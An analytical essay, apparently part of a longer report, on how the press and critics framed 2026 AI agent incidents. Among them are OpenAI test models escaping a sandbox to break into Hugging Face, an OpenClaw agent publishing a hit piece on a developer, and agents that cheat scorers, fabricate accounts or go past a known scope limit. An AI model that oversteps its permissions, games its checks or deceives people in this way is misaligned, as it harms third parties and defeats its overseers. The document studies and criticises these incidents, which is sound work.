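The early reports identified the two parties correctly, even when they described the software as angry. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer* described a "disgruntled bot", and PC Gamer wrote that the bot had "retaliated". Ars Technica made a different error when it attributed sentences to Shambaugh that he had never written. Shambaugh recounts that the site took the article down and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations. He also estimated that a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where people had followed a link straight to its blog.

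The Guardian made the more consequential error on 27 March, in its coverage of the CLTR study. Slashdot's *Number of AI Chatbots Ignoring Human Instructions Increasing, Study Says* reproduced the passage, which said Rathbun "tried to shame its human controller who blocked them from taking a certain action". Shambaugh had never controlled the agent. The newspaper had conflated him with the anonymous operator, so it presented the victim as the agent's owner and left out the person who set it up.

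The study itself distinguished the agent's deployer from the person it harmed. The blog post *Controller Error*, drafted with the help of an AI model, quotes the study's description of an agent that acted outside "the intentions of the deployer" and harmed "an individual". The blog's writer had searched the study for "Rathbun", found nothing and at first suspected the Guardian of inventing the connection. But the study did include the case, linked to Shambaugh's posts, as its highest-scoring incident. The writer reported the Guardian's error, but the article was still uncorrected when the post was published.

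By then, other sites had repeated it. Inshorts named the wrong victim in its headline, *AI agent shames user for blocking its action*. In Gadget Review's *AI Obedience Is Crumbling*, Rathbun shamed "its user" for "daring to restrict its capabilities". Gadget Review also reported the study's fivefold rise in incidents between October and March as a jump of 500 percent, but the increase was 400 percent. Neither figure shows that agents were getting worse. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) wanted evidence from outside the laboratory, so for *Scheming in the wild* they collected it from users' posts on X. OpenClaw appeared during those months, so more people had agents whose problems they could report.

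The Guardian's version makes the agent more rebellious but the harm less serious, because a man whose own agent insults him can switch it off. Shambaugh couldn't switch Rathbun off, change its instructions or find out whose it was. *Controller Error* argues that the mistake also changes which remedy people want. People who blame a rebellious machine will want to restrict what AI can do, while people who blame an owner who walked away will want ways to trace an agent to its owner and hold that person liable.

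Even the study's description may be too generous to the operator. Shambaugh thought the attack most likely fitted the agent's instructions, which told it to push back and to "call things out". If so, the operator hadn't intended the attack but could have predicted it.

### Who has to be careful

In this storyline, the danger comes mostly from many small harms. If one in a thousand of OpenClaw's claimed users had a serious accident in a year, there would be about 3,000 accidents, and few would make the news. Nobody has measured the real rate. The usual advice is to limit an agent's permissions, make it ask before doing anything irreversible, and learn how it can fail.

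The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) turns much of this advice into principles for managing agents. One is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task needs. Yue's agent needed to read her mail and make suggestions, but it didn't need to be able to delete anything. Another is interruptibility. A stop button that worked from her phone would have saved many of the emails.

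Human oversight, another of the principles, is harder to get right. Ash asked for confirmation before resetting its email, but it asked the stranger who wanted the reset. A confirmation step protects an owner only if the question reaches the owner and the owner is willing to keep answering. Rathbun's operator found the questions a nuisance and told the agent to stop asking.

Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, wanted users to take some of this responsibility. He told AFP that he had deliberately not made the program simpler, so that people would read about mistakes and prompt injection first. Whitmore replied in the same story that expecting users to build their own protections was "pretty unrealistic", because people try new things before they ask how to secure them. Her company sells such protections, but Yue's experience supports her. Yue works on AI safety and still lost 200 emails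 after weeks of testing, so telling other users to be careful won't prevent much.

Caution also doesn't protect people who never chose to use an agent, such as Shambaugh. In *Agents of Chaos*, the mailbox that leaked its owner's bank details also held a personal secret about someone else, who had no say in how the agent was set up.

Users can't leave security entirely to developers, though. Only the owner knows which files would be painful to lose, and a free program running on a home computer may have no company watching for trouble, as Anthropic was when it caught GTG-1002. An owner can reasonably be expected to decide that an agent may read mail but not delete it, while the developer is responsible for making the software obey that decision, even after the agent has lost track of the instruction.

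## The badly secured product and the oversold danger

Critics of the AI companies tell a story in which the harm is real and a company caused it by giving software too much access and too little supervision. They judge the laboratories' own tests by the same standard. Other sceptics doubt the danger, and think AI companies and security vendors exaggerate what agents can do because alarm attracts investors and customers.

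The two criticisms lead to different conclusions, though they are easy to confuse because both groups dislike the word "rogue" and some people belong to both. If a company carelessly exposed other people's systems, it should pay for the damage and perhaps work under stricter rules. If it is exaggerating its product's powers, it may want stricter rules, since a large company can afford to comply with them and a small rival may not be able to.

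### A task with no way to quit

Eryk Salvaggio makes the fullest case against OpenAI in Cybernetic Forests, where he traces the July attack to the company's own choices. He considers the models less "rogue" than "off leash", since their safety mechanisms were off for the test. OpenAI had given them "a task with no answer, and no way to quit". They had an indirect route to the internet, and nobody was monitoring them.

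Salvaggio compares designing such a system to building a pinball machine for words: engineers set the levers, and the text bounces between them. Training rewards a model for text that ends in an answer a program can check. He says the model therefore learns to favour words such as "perhaps", which keep the text going until it arrives at an answer. In his account, a "perhaps" in one note started the chain of events by introducing the idea of looking for the answer online. Nobody told the models to hack Hugging Face, but engineers who train a model to find ways into software should expect it to find some they hadn't planned on. Salvaggio calls an account that leaves out these engineers "the system from nowhere".

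Some of this is overstated. The 198 tasks may have answers, even though none of OpenAI's models had ever solved them. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face weren't looking for answers, so the unsolved tasks are a better explanation for why the agents started cheating than for why the cheating reached another company.

Salvaggio also quotes an agent that called the attack "outside intended scope", then decided to continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. He takes this as a sign of what an impossible task does to a model. But it also shows that the agent had some information about the limit and went past it. This doesn't excuse OpenAI, which is responsible for the models' training as well as for the test, but it suggests that a better-designed test would have solved only part of the problem.

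### A goal without limits

The law scholar Deven Desai argues more generally in *The ‘War Games’ problem* that computer scientists have long known how to keep AI under control, and that the trouble starts when people give an agent a goal without controlling what it can and can't do. His example is the 1983 film *WarGames*, in which a teenage hacker unknowingly starts a war simulation on a military computer, which then locks officers out of their system while it looks for the launch codes. The computer does this because its designers never ruled out that way of playing the game, not because it is hostile to humanity like Skynet.

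Garrett Gross, a security specialist who has seen the film more than 20 times, drew a similar lesson for IT Brew. He wants people to write rules in advance about what a machine may do, and software to enforce them. One rule would stop the computer in the film from changing administrators' passwords. He says a defender who has to wait for someone to click "approve" during an attack has "already lost", so he doesn't want security to depend on a person approving each response.

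Gross accepts that nobody can foresee every scenario, which is the main weakness of this approach. OpenAI had restricted the models' access to the network, but the models got out by using a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. OpenAI relied on a single barrier to enforce the restriction and wasn't watching for a breach. Desai's argument fits the British government's test better, because AISI had left the internet open.

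### "Rogue" as an excuse

In September OpenAI disclosed more incidents. Its agents had got into outside databases, including some belonging to the Australian and American governments, after failing to complete their tasks in the ordinary way. The New York Times reported that the tasks were relatively mundane data collection. The journalist Eoin Higgins (2026) argues in *There are no “rogue” AI agents* that the stories that followed let the company "off the hook".

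Higgins argues that an agent goes rogue only if it independently decides to do something prohibited, and he saw no sign that OpenAI had prohibited hacking. Although the agents' behaviour was unexpected, they were unrestricted. For the same reason, he objects to OpenAI's statement that its agents had sent data to outside services "when they shouldn't have". The data included images that people had uploaded, which agents posted elsewhere in 53 cases. That wording places responsibility on the agents, although OpenAI had given them the images and the connection.

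Higgins has little evidence that the agents were unrestricted. He infers it from a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that mentions a review of the agents' internet use but doesn't say what the agents had been told. He also thinks the lack of a rule against hacking suggests that OpenAI wanted to see whether the agents would do it, but carelessness would explain it just as well. Most people sent to collect public statistics wouldn't need a written rule against breaking into the archive. If agents do need one, that is worth reporting, whatever word the headline uses.

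His practical point is stronger. Ramy Rahman, an engineer at the security company ArmorCode, told him the challenge was "extending the right amount of privilege to the AI". A reader who thinks an agent rebelled is less likely to ask who gave it that privilege.

On the same day, Jim Stewartson (2026) proposed a replacement for "rogue" in *"Swarms of Rogue Agents" Means MALWARE*. Stewartson has worked in technology for more than 35 years and has run dozens of software teams. If one of those teams had given him OpenAI's report on its incidents, he wrote, he would have fired the managers responsible and shut down the product "until it stops committing crimes". The report frightened him because it made the company look unqualified. He saw the attacks as thousands of copies of one program forcing their way to a solution, without intelligence. He also rebuked his congressman, Ted Lieu, for calling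 the models "depraved".

Stewartson's word, "malware", avoids attributing a doubtful motive to the machine. People remove a computer virus and try to find out who released it, without asking what it wants. But the word normally means software made to do harm, and OpenAI's customers use some of the same models for ordinary work. It also implies that OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face, which Hugging Face's own chief executive didn't believe.

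### Making the company pay

If the company caused the harm, the remedies are liability and ordinary security engineering, such as least privilege, monitoring and a working stop button. OpenAI's own estimate of what better monitoring would have caught is good evidence that these measures would help.

Liability is harder to establish. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins points out that hacking is a crime when someone does it "knowingly", and OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face. A civil negligence claim doesn't require intent and generally depends on whether the company took reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm.

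OpenAI's description of the attack as "unprecedented" may therefore be legally useful, because a company can more easily claim not to have foreseen something that had never happened before. But Hugging Face said in its first announcement that the attack matched a scenario that "the industry has been forecasting". Since July, it has been even harder for a laboratory to claim surprise.

Victims also can't sue unless they know that someone has harmed them, and the organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed. The threat of a lawsuit gives a company in Anthropic's position a reason to keep quiet, so liability would probably work badly without a duty to report such incidents.

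### "Very good storytelling"

Hutchins also made the best-known version of the claim that the Hugging Face announcement was a publicity stunt. He joked on LinkedIn that if he had committed felony hacking, his press release would have come from lawyers, not "my marketing team". He told Straight Arrow that the announcement was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". He accused OpenAI of profiting from the way it told the story, but he accepted that the attack happened and mattered. He thought the real story was that OpenAI had been "completely reckless" with its models.

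Heather Ceylan, the security chief at the software company Box, thought the publicity was "a little too clean" because both companies came out looking good. OpenAI could show off a frightening capability while appearing responsible, and Hugging Face could promote open collaboration. Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a Bavarian media lab, summarized OpenAI's message as "it went rogue, so it's not us to blame". The word "rogue" came from headline writers, but OpenAI's post made the models the main actors. Klingebiel called this "very good storytelling" and said it worked because journalists on deadline have to be fast. One American broadcaster ran a headline in which OpenAI said its technology "acted on its own".

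In 2019 OpenAI declined to release the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, saying it was too dangerous. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Hindustan Times in *‘Primarily a PR story’* that the July announcement was part of the same campaign. He said the campaign explicitly presented the technology as dangerous and implicitly presented it as "powerful and worthy of large investments" and deserving of a privileged place in regulation.

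He also thought the danger was smaller than it sounded, because models that find security flaws can help to repair them. He expected systems to become more secure if attackers and defenders had comparable tools. In July they did not have comparable tools, and Hugging Face had to investigate the attack with a Chinese model because the safeguards on OpenAI's and Anthropic's commercial models stopped them from analysing it.

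The journalist who interviewed Thickstun went further and wrote that the models had run "automated vulnerability scans" on Hugging Face. A scan only looks for weaknesses, but the intruder had reached internal datasets and credentials, so on this point the sceptical account was less accurate than many of the alarmed ones.

*OpenAI turns a semantic problem into a global crisis* (2026), a column on the Irish technology site TechCentral.ie, is sceptical without playing down the attack. The columnist translated "escaped containment" as a software bug and "went rogue" as doing literally what it was told. He found the dramatic versions "very flattering to OpenAI", but still worried that a badly specified objective had led to a break-in. He also pointed out that nobody could check whether the models had gone to Hugging Face for the answers, because that account came from an interested party. A month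 later, the August investigations showed that most of the models had not gone there for the answers.

### Casey Newton's replies

Casey Newton, who writes a newsletter about technology companies, posted on the social network Bluesky about the attack and received many hostile replies. He answered three of them in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI but also benefits if people think AI is powerful.

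Newton replied to those who said it was all marketing that OpenAI had lost control of its models, failed to notice for several days that they had hacked a partner, and ended up in a matter involving law enforcement. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks OpenAI staged or invented the attack, and Hugging Face had also published its account and reported the intrusion before OpenAI came forward. But Hutchins and Thickstun weren't claiming that OpenAI had invented anything. Newton concedes that OpenAI might benefit from presenting a security failure as proof of its models' abilities, but doubts the benefit outweighs the risk. Most of their criticism therefore still holds, since a company can be worse off after a failure and still describe it in the way that benefits it most.

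He compares the people who "follow the money" to climate deniers who say scientists are in it for the grants. The comparison is unfair because many independent groups have measured the climate, whereas in late July almost everything known about how the models behaved in the test came from the company that had lost control of them.

Another correspondent told Newton that agents have no agency, so there was no intent to fear. He answers that the laboratories are responsible for how their models behave and don't fully control them. His reply succeeds without settling whether an agent can intend anything, because an agent without intentions can still be dangerous, just as a driverless lorry rolling downhill is.

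Others said the models had merely reproduced their training data, which included hacker stories and science fiction. Newton considers this "beside the point", since a company whose servers are under attack won't care where the attacker got the idea. If fiction about dangerous machines helps produce them, he adds, people should worry more. He is right that the explanation doesn't make the attack less dangerous, but whoever has to correct the behaviour needs to know its source. OpenAI's finding that its training had reinforced cheating is a more useful explanation than science fiction, because the company can change how it trains its models.

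Newton describes all three arguments as invitations to stop thinking about AI. That may be true of his correspondents on Bluesky, but it doesn't fit Salvaggio or Higgins, who reject the talk of rebellion and want people to pay more attention to the companies.

### What OpenAI gained

The claim about marketing holds only if a company gains from announcing that its own product committed a break-in. It could gain if investors and customers conclude that the product must be very capable. Thickstun describes such a message but gives no evidence that investors drew that conclusion.

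The possible drawbacks of advertising a product's danger are easier to identify. OpenAI's safety policy lists a "critical" level of hacking ability, and Newton thought the July models had reached it. Under the policy, OpenAI will "halt further development" of a critical model until it has adequate safeguards, so an announcement meant to impress investors also raised the question of whether the company had to stop work. OpenAI didn't answer when Newton asked. Klingebiel thinks the industry's boasts about dangerous and job-destroying products have also caused the public backlash against it.

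Meta's and Anthropic's behaviour is some evidence that companies see such failures as unwelcome publicity, not as good advertising for their models. Meta's incident became public through a leak, and Anthropic explained its own incidents in a way that made Claude sound less formidable. OpenAI's case was different because the victim had already gone public and might have identified the source.

By the time OpenAI spoke, it was probably choosing between announcing the failure and waiting for someone else to do so. Going first let it choose the words that reporters would copy, which helped OpenAI even if the failure was a serious loss.

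Other companies gained without having done anything wrong. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that within days, many AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government not to ban open models. OpenAI added its signature after the letter was published. Dozens of companies, led by the chipmaker Nvidia, then formed an alliance to build open security tools. They had a good example in Hugging Face, which had used an open model to investigate the attack. Newton regarded the alliance as mostly a lobbying effort. Nvidia had at least as much to gain from the attack as OpenAI did, and nobody takes that as evidence that Nvidia arranged it.

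### Who supplies the stories

Klingebiel's remark about deadlines fits older research on AI news. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes a 2018 study of British media which found that nearly 60 percent of articles about AI were tied to an industry product, initiative or announcement. Industry also supplied 33 percent of the distinct sources, almost twice as many as universities. Researchers in Canada found that newspapers and broadcasters there covered AI mainly as business news and quoted very few critics.

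These studies show that reporters relied heavily on industry, but they don't show that industry used reporters to spread alarm. A review of 30 studies found that the coverage was mostly positive. Most of the research predates the boom in chatbots, let alone agents. Early work on British headlines about the newer systems found more warnings of imminent danger alongside the promises, so the tone may have changed while the sources stayed the same.

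Stories about agents probably make reporters even more dependent on companies, because usually only the operator has records of what an agent did, as in the GTG-1002 case. For attacks in the wild, reporters turn to security vendors, who can see their customers' systems and also sell protection against what they find. This commercial interest doesn't make their findings wrong. Wiz sells cloud security, yet its work on Moltbook made the agents there look far less impressive.

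A claim can grow as people repeat it, even when nobody means to exaggerate. In June the Associated Press reported that Anthropic's Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified American government systems, and people began asking whether it had hacked the National Security Agency. Shoshanna Cox, a cyber analyst, replied that Mythos would first have to "drive itself to Fort Meade, then find parking" to reach computers with no outside connection.

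### The 80 percent that came from eight gangs

A statistic about ransomware shows how a vendor's interest, a university's name and hurried reporting can combine. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) examined 2,811 ransomware attacks from 2023 and 2024 and attributed 80.83 percent of them to groups that used AI. Two of the four authors were researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management. The other two worked for Safe Security, which sells an AI-driven system for measuring cyber risk.

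The figure counts every attack by eight gangs that Siegel and colleagues considered "AI-enabled", whether or not the attack itself used AI. The eight totals, from 815 for LockBit down to 74 for FunkSec, add up to exactly 2,272, which is 80.83 percent of 2,811. If a gang had used AI to polish one email, all its attacks would have counted. The result therefore depends almost entirely on which gangs were on the list. Without LockBit, it would have been 52 percent.

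The evidence for listing the gangs was poor. Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-Linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, found that none of the American government advisories cited in the paper mentioned AI. The source for another gang, Akira, was a web page whose title predicted that the gang would start AI-driven attacks in 2025, after the period in question. Only FunkSec's source had a title that described a gang already powered by AI, and FunkSec accounted for 2.6 percent of the attacks.

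The paper's own summary turns a statement about gangs into one about attacks, saying that AI "drives 80% of the ransomware attacks", and its subtitle makes the same claim. By September the trade press was repeating it. Security Boulevard's *Artificial Intelligence Used in 80% of Ransomware Attacks* (2025) reported that attackers had used AI 80.8 percent of the time. In *When Ransomware Meets AI*, Sivesind (2025) wrote that the statistic "isn't theoretical" and added that criminals were deploying agents that could run whole campaigns by themselves, a claim that the count of attacks does not support.

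Security researchers noticed the paper in October. Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many of the gangs, called it "absolutely ridiculous" and said it claimed without any evidence that almost every major group used AI. The paper described WannaCry, a worm from 2017, as an AI-powered attack. Hutchins, who had stopped WannaCry, said he burst out laughing at the title and laughed harder at the method. MIT Sloan took the paper down and posted a note saying it was being updated, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). Michael Siegel, the lead author, said its main points were that criminals' use of AI was increasing and that someone should find a way to measure it. His position is reasonable, but it implies that the measurement doesn't yet exist, so the paper shouldn't have reported a figure to two decimal places.

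After The Register reported the withdrawal, TechRadar covered it too, as did Techzine in *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*. By then the figure had been circulating for months, and a company that had bought an AI security product because of it would have had no particular reason to see the correction.

Gooding, in an article on another security vendor's site, discusses a survey paid for by the security company CrowdStrike, in which 38 percent of security chiefs named AI-enabled ransomware as their top concern. A threat analyst she quotes objected that such surveys measure what people fear. That fear may come partly from earlier headlines, and a story based on the survey would then present the effect of news coverage as new evidence of the threat. Gooding contrasts these claims with data from actual break-ins. Criminals still mostly got in with stolen passwords or through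 known kinds of software flaw, so spending on an exotic threat may leave less money for protecting passwords.

Sceptics spread bad numbers too. According to Wiblin, the popular claim that 95 percent of corporate AI pilots fail comes from another MIT report, in which 80 percent of the companies surveyed had never tried a pilot.

Beaumont said in 2025 that he had never seen an AI ransomware incident, but Sophos (2026), a security vendor, has since described a criminal who had about a dozen agents write and test malicious software, then used the results to steal data and deploy ransomware. The agents did in days what would have taken a person weeks. Still, Sophos reports that AI is changing the speed of attacks more than their methods. Attackers still have to find a way in and leave traces that defenders can look for.

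## Did the agents act on their own, and does the wording matter?

People who argue over whether OpenAI's agents "went rogue" in July often agree about what the agents did but disagree about what the phrase means. It can mean that an agent adopted a new goal, that it pursued its assigned goal by forbidden means, or that its operators couldn't stop it. Headlines seldom make clear which meaning the writer intended. The blogger ndurner collected several in *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t*. TIME asked how OpenAI "lost control" of a model, which concerns whether OpenAI could stop it. Fortune used the words "autonomously decide" to describe the models hacking another company, which suggests that the models came up with the idea.

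### A goal of its own

The July attack fits this meaning least well. The investigators from METR and Redwood Research reported no aim on the models' part beyond passing the test. In Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face*, Daniel Hulme, who runs the AI safety company Conscium, said that "models don't have intent; humans have the intent". Hulme is talking about all models, whatever they do, so no finding about the July attack could support or undermine his claim.

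Comparing what the agents did with what OpenAI wanted is more useful, but "the goal" can mean two things. OpenAI's staff wanted the agents to turn known software flaws into working attacks on the test's targets, while training had rewarded high scores. An agent that tampers with the scorer pursues a high score at the expense of the task, so it has already departed from what its operators intended. Some agents departed further and risked their own tasks to learn something for the others. But nobody has found an agent in the records that was trying to gain power or survive for its own sake.

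### The assigned goal by forbidden means

Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, didn't think OpenAI's agent had gone "rogue". "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he said in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, adding that the agent had basically cheated. In the same article, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, accepted the word for behaviour that went far beyond what OpenAI intended. He said hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to finish the task.

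It is unclear whether OpenAI had written such a list. According to Straight Arrow, OpenAI prompted the model to "pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". In *The Hugging Face Incident*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander assumes that nothing in the prompt ruled out hacking other AI companies. He still thinks people are missing the point if they play the case down as something other than a misaligned AI going rogue. But OpenAI's network restrictions were a prohibition expressed in software, and at least one agent recognised that the attack was arguably unauthorised.

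Justin Cappos, a computer scientist, said in NYU's *What Went Wrong* that models will pursue an assigned goal by any available means unless their developers train them otherwise. If he is right, models without that training can be expected to use forbidden means. He also thinks competition gives a company little reason to impose safety controls when its rivals don't. The security analyst Rich Mogull called the attack a "textbook alignment failure", and "the boring kind".

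Scientific American explained that "rogue" suggests an agent that rebelled or became malicious. But the magazine had used the word itself in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, where it also wrote that the agent "ran amok" and "freed itself from confinement".

### Beyond the operator's power to stop

In July the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reconstructed the dates, mostly from a Reuters report, in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*. The attempt to leave the sandbox began on 9 July, and the intrusion at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI worked out that its own model was responsible only sometime between 18 and 20 July. DIGIT, a Scottish technology site, reported that Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the activity by the time the two companies spoke.

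Mowshowitz concluded that OpenAI "just didn't look". Stephen Casper, who teaches public policy at Harvard, was surprised to learn that OpenAI had only now begun to monitor an agent's whole sequence of actions rather than each step alone. The records point to the same failure. The attack faded when something ended many of the runs on 12 July, so the agents could be stopped, but OpenAI didn't know that it needed to stop them.

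For those few days OpenAI had still lost control in practice, since a company can't limit an agent that it isn't watching. But an unwatched agent needs a different remedy from one that resists being switched off. In the week of OpenAI's disclosure, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down. OpenAI apparently could have done that in July if an alarm had alerted someone.

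### Buckley's dog and Häggström's paperclips

The clearest dispute about the word "rogue" began on 25 July, when Live Science published an interview with Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity at Loughborough University. Buckley was "wary of jumping to 'rogue AI'". He said the models hadn't developed an agenda or decided to attack "while twirling their digital moustache". He compared OpenAI to someone who asks a dog to fetch a ball and leaves the garden gate open. If the easiest ball to find is in the park, the dog will go there, and its owner has underestimated how literally it would take the task. Buckley blamed the people who rewarded success, relaxed the usual controls and didn't expect the model to take the route it did.

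Six days later, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström replied in *Going rogue*. He found "little or nothing to object to" in the article's account of events and agreed that the models had kept the objective they were given, but he called the claim that they "didn't go rogue" deeply misleading.

Häggström's reason comes from a well-known thought experiment about an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI is so good at this that it turns everything within reach, including people, into paperclips, yet it never changes its goal or bears anyone ill will. He argues that if such a machine hasn't gone rogue, then hearing that an AI hasn't gone rogue is no reason to stop worrying.

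Buckley said that security professionals should take seriously the models' ability to chain several flaws together. In a comment quoted by SmartBrief's *Escape from AI*, he said the lesson was not that Skynet had arrived but that "our assumptions about containment need to be much stronger". The reassuring tone came mainly from Live Science's headline, which began with "No". Much of the disagreement is therefore about what "rogue" connotes. Buckley rejects the word because he thinks it implies malice, while Häggström wants to keep it because to him it conveys danger.

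Buckley and Häggström seem to differ about what needs fixing. In Buckley's comparison, a closed gate would have kept the dog at home. Häggström's example implies that a capable enough agent will get past most gates if its goal gives it a reason to. The events of July support Häggström, because OpenAI had contained its agents, though not well, and they found a way out that nobody had known about. Buckley's open gate better describes Anthropic's tests. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of St. Gallen, warned in the same Live Science article that containment becomes harder to guarantee as models get better at the skills such tests measure.

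The paperclip thought experiment shows that giving a machine a goal doesn't guarantee that it will be safe. But it isn't enough to judge how worried to be, because nobody can interrupt the imagined machine, while the July agents stopped when their runs ended.

### The case against human terms

On 23 September the Associated Press Stylebook posted a reminder that AI systems "do not think, feel, want or understand" and told writers to avoid giving them human characteristics. *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown* (Landymore, 2026) described the angry response. The agency's own reporters hadn't always been so strict. *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?* (Newport) noted that the AP's report on the July hack included the line "to be fair, James Cameron did warn us", a reference to the director of *The Terminator*.

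A month later, in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’*, Anika Collier Navaroli answered a journalist's question about the guidance. She relayed the AP's suggestion to report instead on a system's function, performance and makers, and on the people it may affect. This is good advice whether or not machines have minds.

Her example is less convincing. A young relative of hers had connected an iPad to a hotel's Wi-Fi, having learned on an earlier holiday that the password was a last name and a room number. Nobody would say the child had "escaped containment", but the child used a password meant for guests, whereas the agents used stolen credentials. Navaroli also credits the child with "a ton of motivation", which is close to wanting, and the AP says AI systems don't want things.

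The main argument against describing agents in human terms is about accountability. In August, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *‘Going rogue’* that if people believe agents act autonomously, "human responsibility for what is being built dissipates". He quoted the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who thinks such language makes controlling AI "much harder than it already is". Seth had told the BBC that Anthropic's agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". That is only partly true. Anthropic had ordered the hacking, but one model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, and another carried on. Calling both models obedient hides this difference, which matters most to the next company whose systems an agent could attack.

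Ahmed also quoted Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, on what she calls "accountability laundering". Months before the summer's incidents, she described a shell game in which the designer, the deployer, the business customer and the end user can each say that they don't yet know who is responsible. Companies could avoid responsibility this way even in plain language, so better verbs would remove only one of several excuses.

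Wording has more direct consequences in law. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) points out that a rule about what happens when "AI makes a decision" blurs the difference between a program producing an output and an official choosing to act on it. It recommends verbs such as "detect", "score" and "rank" for software, and keeping "decide" for people and institutions. It also argues that a purchasing contract for software that can "see an apple" is less useful than one that states the image conditions and the tolerable error rate.

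Using "decide" only for people works for a benefits office, where an official could have rejected the score. It works badly for the July attack, because people at OpenAI decided to run the test with reduced safeguards, but no one there decided to attack Hugging Face. A writer who follows this rule must leave out the decision to attack or invent a person who made it.

Other critics go much further. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, object even to "ignore", because only something that can pay attention can ignore anything. They quote the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 about researchers who named part of a program "UNDERSTAND". He told them to call it "G0034" and then see whether they could convince anyone that it understood something. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), in *A New Year’s Resolution for Everyone*, suggest writing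 that a chatbot "produced inconsistent outputs" rather than that it changed its mind.

Describing AI in human terms has led reporters into factual errors. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* describes how headlines treated a text by Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, as an apology for images that may have broken American law. A user had asked Grok to write a "heartfelt apology". xAI had issued no statement, and Grok couldn't have investigated what went wrong. Reporters who asked who was apologising would have dropped the story or written a better one about xAI's silence.

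The critics worry about different mistakes. Davis, in *AI needs a new vocabulary*, argues that human terms can exaggerate a threat, while the accountability critics think such terms let a company off too lightly. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson accepts that the danger is real and says "the failures were human". In *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, she borrows the writer Steven Poole's word "unspeak" for terms that present an argument as a description. She applies it to "labs" too, since AI companies are businesses raising billions of dollars. Her care over wording didn't prevent an error about dates. She says the attacks on Hugging Face ran from May to late July, but the break-in took a few days in July.

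### What plain words can hide

Employees of three AI companies objected to the AP's post. Alan Rozenshtein of Anthropic doubted that a style book should make "such confident metaphysical pronouncements". Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, pointed out that an AP film review had described the robot Optimus Prime as mourning and loving. He argued that people use such words all the time without meaning them literally. But someone reading about a hack may not know which words to take literally, whereas a cinema audience knows that Optimus Prime is made up.

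Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that AIs "*clearly* think and understand", and cited their success with a famous mathematical problem. This is a reasonable argument that AIs think, if thinking means working through a problem to a result, but it has no bearing on whether they feel or want anything. The AP used four verbs in one sentence, and the evidence for each is different.

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who helped research Dwarkesh Patel's essay, made a more practical case in Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI*, saying it was "extremely hard" to talk about the incident without such language. He compared earlier cheating by models to students glancing at an answer sheet, and the July incident to a whole class secretly planning to break into the teacher's office and rewrite their answers. The usual technical term, "reward hacking", covers both, as well as the program that circled for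 points in a boat race, so a reader who saw only that term wouldn't learn that anything had changed.

Concealment is also hard to describe mechanically. AISI avoided "rogue" but used "deception" for the agent that invented people to pressure a software maintainer. Someone describing this mechanically might say that the system created several accounts and posted comments from them, which would be accurate but leave out what the accounts were for.

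An investigator can call an agent's behaviour "deception" if the agent produces false information and someone's believing it would help to finish the task, without supposing that the agent feels anything. Investigators can test this, for instance by checking whether the invented people still appear when no maintainer has to approve the code. They can also test "planned", because a plan contains early steps that are useless without the later ones. No similar check exists for "delighted". A newsroom could keep the verbs that can be checked against records and drop the ones about inner life, a distinction Patel didn't make when he defended his own language. "Wanted" is a borderline case, and "was trying to" usually conveys the same meaning while implying less about inner life.

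### One headline rewritten

On 22 July, Fortune published *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026), a title that makes the models the actors. Simon Willison's title from the same day, *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, makes the company the actor. The fourth title in the table is OpenAI's own, and the second and third are invented.

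| Version | Headline | Omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Human terms | "OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face" | The hacking test, the reduced safeguards and the failed network barrier |
| Mechanical terms | "Test software ran unauthorised commands on Hugging Face servers" | Whose software it was, and that it chose the target and worked towards it for days |
| The company as actor | "OpenAI broke into Hugging Face during a security test" | That nobody at OpenAI ordered the break-in or knew of it |
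| The company's own terms | "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation" | Who attacked whom |

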